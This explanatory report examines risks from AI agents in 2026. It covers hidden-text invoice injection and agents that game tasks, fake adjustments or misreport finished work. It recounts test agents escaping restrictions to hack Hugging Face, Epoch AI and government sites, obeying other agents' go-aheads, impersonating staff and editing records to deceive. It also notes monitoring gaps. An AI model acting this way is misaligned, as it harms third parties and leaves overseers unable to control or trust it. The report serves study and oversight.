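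A safer product can have more advisories if researchers find a larger share of its flaws. For example, a product with 40 flaws would have 20 advisories if researchers found half of them, while one with 100 flaws would have 10 if they found a tenth. Frequent releases also complicate the comparison because each can add or remove flaws, and seven projects in OWASP's survey release updates at least daily.

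The list also counts public code repositories, so a fault that a company fixes on its own servers may not appear on it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, was one of the most serious of its kind, yet Copilot is not among the five. A low count for an assistant such as dots or Duet would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe.

### Why there are so few confirmed losses

The small number of confirmed losses from deceiving agents can be read as reassuring. Millions of people use these products and researchers have published working attacks for years, so criminals have had plenty of chances to exploit unfixed flaws. If theft through agents were easy and profitable, some victims should have noticed by now, especially when money went missing. The safeguards may be working, since newer models resist known attacks much better and most products still ask before a payment.

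Alternatively, attackers may not yet have invested in attacking agents. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents have become more valuable targets and automation has made attacks cheaper. It also notes that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful tasks reliably in the past. Dots and Duet opened to customers only in autumn 2026, so many people have had such agents only for a short time.

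A rough calculation shows how agents could be vulnerable and still attract few thieves. Suppose a criminal sends 100,000 false invoices and one in 10,000 recipients pays, which gives ten thefts. Now suppose the invoices target agents instead. If one recipient in 1,000 has an agent that can pay bills, and the attack fools one in 100 of those agents, there is only one theft, so the criminal does better by deceiving people. If one recipient in 20 had such an agent, the same attack would produce 50 thefts, even though the agents were no easier to fool.

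This suggests that the lack of losses is due more to how few agents can yet spend money than to how safe they are. Criminals may not wait for such agents to become common, though, because adding hidden text to a fraudulent invoice takes almost no effort and the visible part can still fool a person. Harmful attacks through coding agents may already have begun, since developers' machines hold credentials that thieves clearly want.

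### What nobody has counted

Calculating a loss rate requires the number of thefts and the number of agent sessions in which a theft could have happened. Developers know how many sessions they run but don't publish a matching count of confirmed incidents. Victims may know they lost money but not that an agent was involved. If the joinery firm paid a stranger £1,840, the bank would probably record it as invoice fraud, and nobody would ask whether an agent had read the email.

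Many employers couldn't say how much harm attackers have done through agents. According to IBM data in OWASP's report, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that staff use without approval.

New laws will produce some incident reports. Help Net Security lists deadlines of four hours for major incidents under DORA, the European Union's rules for financial firms, and 24 hours for an early warning under NIS2, its wider cyber security law. It also lists 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act and 15 days under California's SB 53. But these laws mainly cover financial firms, essential services and large AI developers, and the deadlines are for serious incidents, so a payment stolen from a small firm would rarely qualify.

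Imperfect figures could still be useful. If a developer ran 10 million sessions and no thefts were discovered, the 95% upper limit on the theft rate would be about three in 10 million, provided that any theft would have been discovered. If only one theft in 100 were discovered, the limit would be about three in 100,000 sessions. That is still far below one theft in 368 Fridays, the rate at which letting the agent pay would stop being worthwhile for the joinery firm's owner.

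However, the sessions would have to resemble hers. Ten million requests to summarise a web page would not measure the risk of letting an agent pay invoices. If there were only 10,000 sessions in which an agent read strangers' mail and could make payments, the same rate of discovery would give a limit of about 3%, more than ten times her break-even point. Developers could supply the missing figure by publishing incidents separately for agents that can send messages, spend money or run code, along with the number of sessions of each kind. Banks could help by asking customers who report a false invoice whether software read it or made the payment.

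## When agents exceed their instructions without an attacker

Agents can also cause harm when nobody has tried to deceive them. On 11 August 2026 Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), published a notice about an AI assistant that someone had used to book gym classes. The assistant got the user the result they had asked for, but it made changes they hadn't approved in the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

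ASD, the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, calls this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. ASD used the case to repeat the joint guidance's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. But booking a gym class looks low-risk, since it involves little money and the user can cancel a mistaken booking. The person who lost out was a stranger, whom a user thinking about their own risks would probably not have considered.

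### How an ordinary goal goes wrong

Suppose the joinery firm's owner asks her agent to make the accounts match the bank statement by Friday. They differ by £410 because someone withdrew cash and left the receipt in the van. The agent searches the mail and finds no explanation. It could tell the owner about the difference, or it could enter a £410 "adjustment" to make the figures match. The agent has permission for every tool call the adjustment requires, and it can truthfully report that the accounts now match.

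Filtering out hostile text would not prevent this failure, and neither would a model that obeyed only its user. The owner asked for a result without limiting how the agent could reach it, and the agent's access allowed a method she hadn't thought of. She could forbid adjustments in her request, but she would also have to foresee every other shortcut. A harness that held all adjustments for her approval would stop this one regardless of the agent's reasoning.

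Training can make agents more likely to look for such routes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, copied the original instead and received a high reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a scorer that checks only the result also rewards cheating. Users have the same difficulty. The joinery owner can see that her accounts match much more easily than she can see why they match.

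### Damage in customers' use

Coding agents have caused some of the clearest losses because they can delete data. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* reproduces a post by a customer of Replit, a company that sells a coding agent. He complained that the agent kept ignoring code freezes (orders to stop changing a program) and then "deleted our production database", the live data his product depended on.

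This is one customer's account, but he was the victim and had watched the agent work for days. A code freeze given only as an instruction works only if the model follows it, but the harness could have denied the agent permission to delete live data.

An agent's own report may also hide the damage. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists an allegation that a coding agent running on Gemini 3.5 disrupted a live website. The developer restored the site by hand. The agent allegedly claimed the repair as its own and produced false records of a consultation and a review of the failure. Google had not independently verified the incident.

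*Agents of Chaos* describes similar behaviour under closer observation. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with agents that could run commands, sometimes using them normally and sometimes trying to cause trouble. The paper reports eleven cases, including destructive actions and data given to people who had no right to it. In several, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate kinds of failure, so they do not show how often agents fail. Anyone who supervises an agent by reading its summary could miss such failures. The joinery firm's owner, for example, would need to check her bank and her accounts directly.

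### Agents that entered outside systems

In 2026, agents also entered or attacked systems whose owners were not involved in the agents' tasks. Most of the well-documented cases happened during tests by AI developers or their contractors.

| Agents | When | Setting | What they reached | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | From April | Security tests | Three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July |
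| Google's Gemini | May | Security test | Three companies' systems | 18 September |
| A Meta model | May | Security test | One outside service | Meta, August |
| OpenAI models | July | Security test | Hugging Face and two other companies' services | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| A gym-booking assistant | Reported in August | Customer's use | The gym's booking system | ABC News, 10 August |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Test with an impossible task | Epoch AI's website, but no private data | Epoch AI |

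AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that protect its products. It had also meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they got round both restrictions. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

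The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into an account at another service. Inside OpenAI's network, they could read 956 stored secrets.

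Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of its internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The company rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it published this account on 16 July, it was still checking whether customers' data was affected and didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack records for Hugging Face's investigators because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the investigators used an open-weight model on their own machines.

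The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many already had the correct answer, but they had read a public description of the scoring and believed that the scorer also checked how they had found it. Some therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which had no effect on their scores because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this.

Tasks that seemed impossible contributed heavily to the intrusion. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47). The gym booking was similar in that the assistant couldn't reserve the classes its user wanted within the gym's rules.

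Agents also took instructions from each other. One recognised that it had no permission to harm a real company and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. An email assistant makes the same mistake when it believes a stranger's claim of permission, but here no outsider was trying to deceive the agent. Some agents refused to take part, and one posted that the attack was outside the task and unethical.

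OpenAI missed chances to stop the intrusion earlier. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the earlier warnings, so the account of those warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

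Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking skills, ran the tests behind the Google, Meta and Anthropic cases and further incidents with OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular attributes all these incidents to the same issue. OpenAI says a misunderstanding with Irregular let its models reach the real internet, although their instructions described the exercise as simulated.

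The harm varied by incident. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that a hostile software package made by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Google's security engineering chief, Heather Adkins, said Gemini had entered three websites that it treated as part of the test, and had stopped each time (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). Google told the three companies. Meta said its case involved neither an escape from a sandbox nor a sophisticated attack.

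Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a supplier-management problem. The correction is fair, since the four cases are not independent evidence. But the environment only made the intrusions possible. A model that noticed it had reached a real company could still stop, as Google says Gemini did.

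The disclosures were slow. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular told Google and the other developers about the incidents in late July. The public learned of Google's case about seven weeks later. A developer that can choose when to publish can wait until a competitor's case has drawn most of the attention.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In October, to see whether agents would do things they had no permission to do, the testing company Trajectory Labs told them to fetch the official answers to nonexistent FrontierMath problems and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. It left on the safeguards that Google builds into its service for developers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

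On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrators' logins and private evaluation records. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. The agents also sent 36,411 requests, about 200 a minute, to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations moved the tests to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again.

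Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch didn't independently check which model was involved, so the claim that it was Gemini relies on Trajectory Labs' account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but admits it should have asked Epoch's permission first. Epoch did agree to later tests, starting on 26 October, so requests it received after that date are not evidence of unauthorised intrusion. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November.

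Agents have also attacked websites while looking for ordinary facts. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a public web-scanning service to trace three attempts to hack providers of public data between May and June. It links at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. A second study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), found failed attacks on the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent reaching information that wasn't already public.

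The tasks seem to have been harmless. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that the agents on the American site were probably answering a benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying. They made more than 200,000 requests before trying to break in. The agents on the Canadian site were apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. An agent can try to hack a site without being told to if it has learned how and normal access fails.

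TechRadar reports a more serious case in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, apparently reached internal infrastructure and wrote files there. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) links to news that the Department of Home Affairs had issued a mandatory Direction to government bodies after an incident at Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Both probably concern an intrusion into a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI's involvement suggests this happened during a test or training run, like the others that summer, but the agent could also have been a customer's. Cable and colleagues separately found an attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. The institute publishes health statistics and doesn't run Medicare, so this may be a different event.

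The public list of cases is certainly incomplete. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who keep finding sites where agents gathered. Their discoveries follow a Reuters report that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

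### What tests can show about products

A customer's agent works under very different conditions from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were told to exploit software, and they had extremely large budgets for reasoning and few safeguards. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release led the attack. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions.

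That large effect supports the case for layered safeguards. But if the safeguards cut the rate of attacks from one run in 50 to one in 5,000, a developer whose customers started a million comparable runs would still expect 200 attacks. Customers rarely set tasks like those in ExploitGym, so the true number could be far lower, but nobody has published a rate for everyday work.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about the incident. They would not have that advantage against a new kind of misbehaviour.

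Other cases are closer to how customers use agents. Trajectory Labs left the built-in safeguards on, and the agents still posed as Epoch's staff. It had told them never to give up, which is unusual, but people do ask for impossible things, such as a table at a full restaurant. The agents on the government websites were doing the kind of research that ChatGPT offers to subscribers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sold to customers, also took part in attacking Hugging Face, although it played a smaller role.

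Tests can therefore show that a model is capable of a harmful shortcut and which conditions encourage one, but not how often customers' agents take such shortcuts. Testers often look for extreme behaviour deliberately, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5. Scientific American reports that the agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute had not expected behaviour this severe, so even professional testers can misjudge how far an agent will go.

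The most relevant lesson for the joinery firm is that an agent needs an acceptable way to stop when a task can't succeed. If it can't explain the £410 difference, it should be able to say so. OpenAI says it is now training models to recognise broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely. Until that works reliably, the owner can say in her request that an unexplained difference is an acceptable result.

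### Whether security has changed priorities

After the summer's incidents, developers delayed work that they had strong commercial reasons to continue. Several of the delays had ended by December 2026.

| Developer | What it held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks in August | It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
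| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after an agent got limited internet access on 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Dots, which OpenAI extended to Plus subscribers on 2 December, run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and its riskier training environments | It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Duet on 21 October |
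| Meta | The launch of its Muse model | It had launched a personal agent called Muse in Singapore by 6 November |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the details of the August pause, and The Straits Times reported the date training resumed. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) and said the pause in training environments lasted several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay when he argued that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

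OpenAI says these pauses significantly delayed its research, and it moved staff to security and safety work. But the pauses were short and mostly affected how developers train and test models. The September pause lasted at most eleven days. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving customers' agents more access, including to mail, shops and signed-in websites.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest exception. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI shelved a planned release because of the fault this section describes. That is better evidence of changed priorities than a pause in training, because customers would have paid for the model. But it is evidence about only one model, and the commercial reasons to release a successor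 remain.

Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws this exposed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

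Google kept releasing models too. According to GeekWeek, it launched Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. That was a week before the agents first probed Epoch's website, but Google knew in September what Gemini had done in Irregular's tests.

### Outside pressure and liability

Governments have mostly asked developers to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives companies little extra incentive unless they would lose customers or investors by breaking it.

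Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is examining several developers. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the attack in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. Investigators have more power than METR and Redwood, so these inquiries could establish facts that OpenAI left outside their review.

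It is still uncertain who must pay when an agent causes a loss. In the tests, responsibility is fairly easy to trace because the developer or its contractor started the agents and controlled their environment. It is harder to trace in the gym case, where the user asked for a booking, the developer built an assistant that broke the gym's rules, and the gym ran a system that let it do so. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list had dealt only with the gym.

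Criminal laws against hacking usually require intent, and the gym-goer apparently never meant the assistant to alter anything. A civil negligence claim would instead depend on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. Published warnings make negligence easier to argue, since a developer or business can no longer call such behaviour unforeseeable. Users may also be liable, as Singapore's authorities have warned consumers.

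If the joinery firm owner's agent hid the missing £410, her firm would bear the loss, and to recover it she would have to show that the developer had promised something better. If the agent secured her timber by cancelling another customer's order, that customer might well claim against her, because the agent acted in her name. She could then try to recover the money from the developer, under the developer's own terms.
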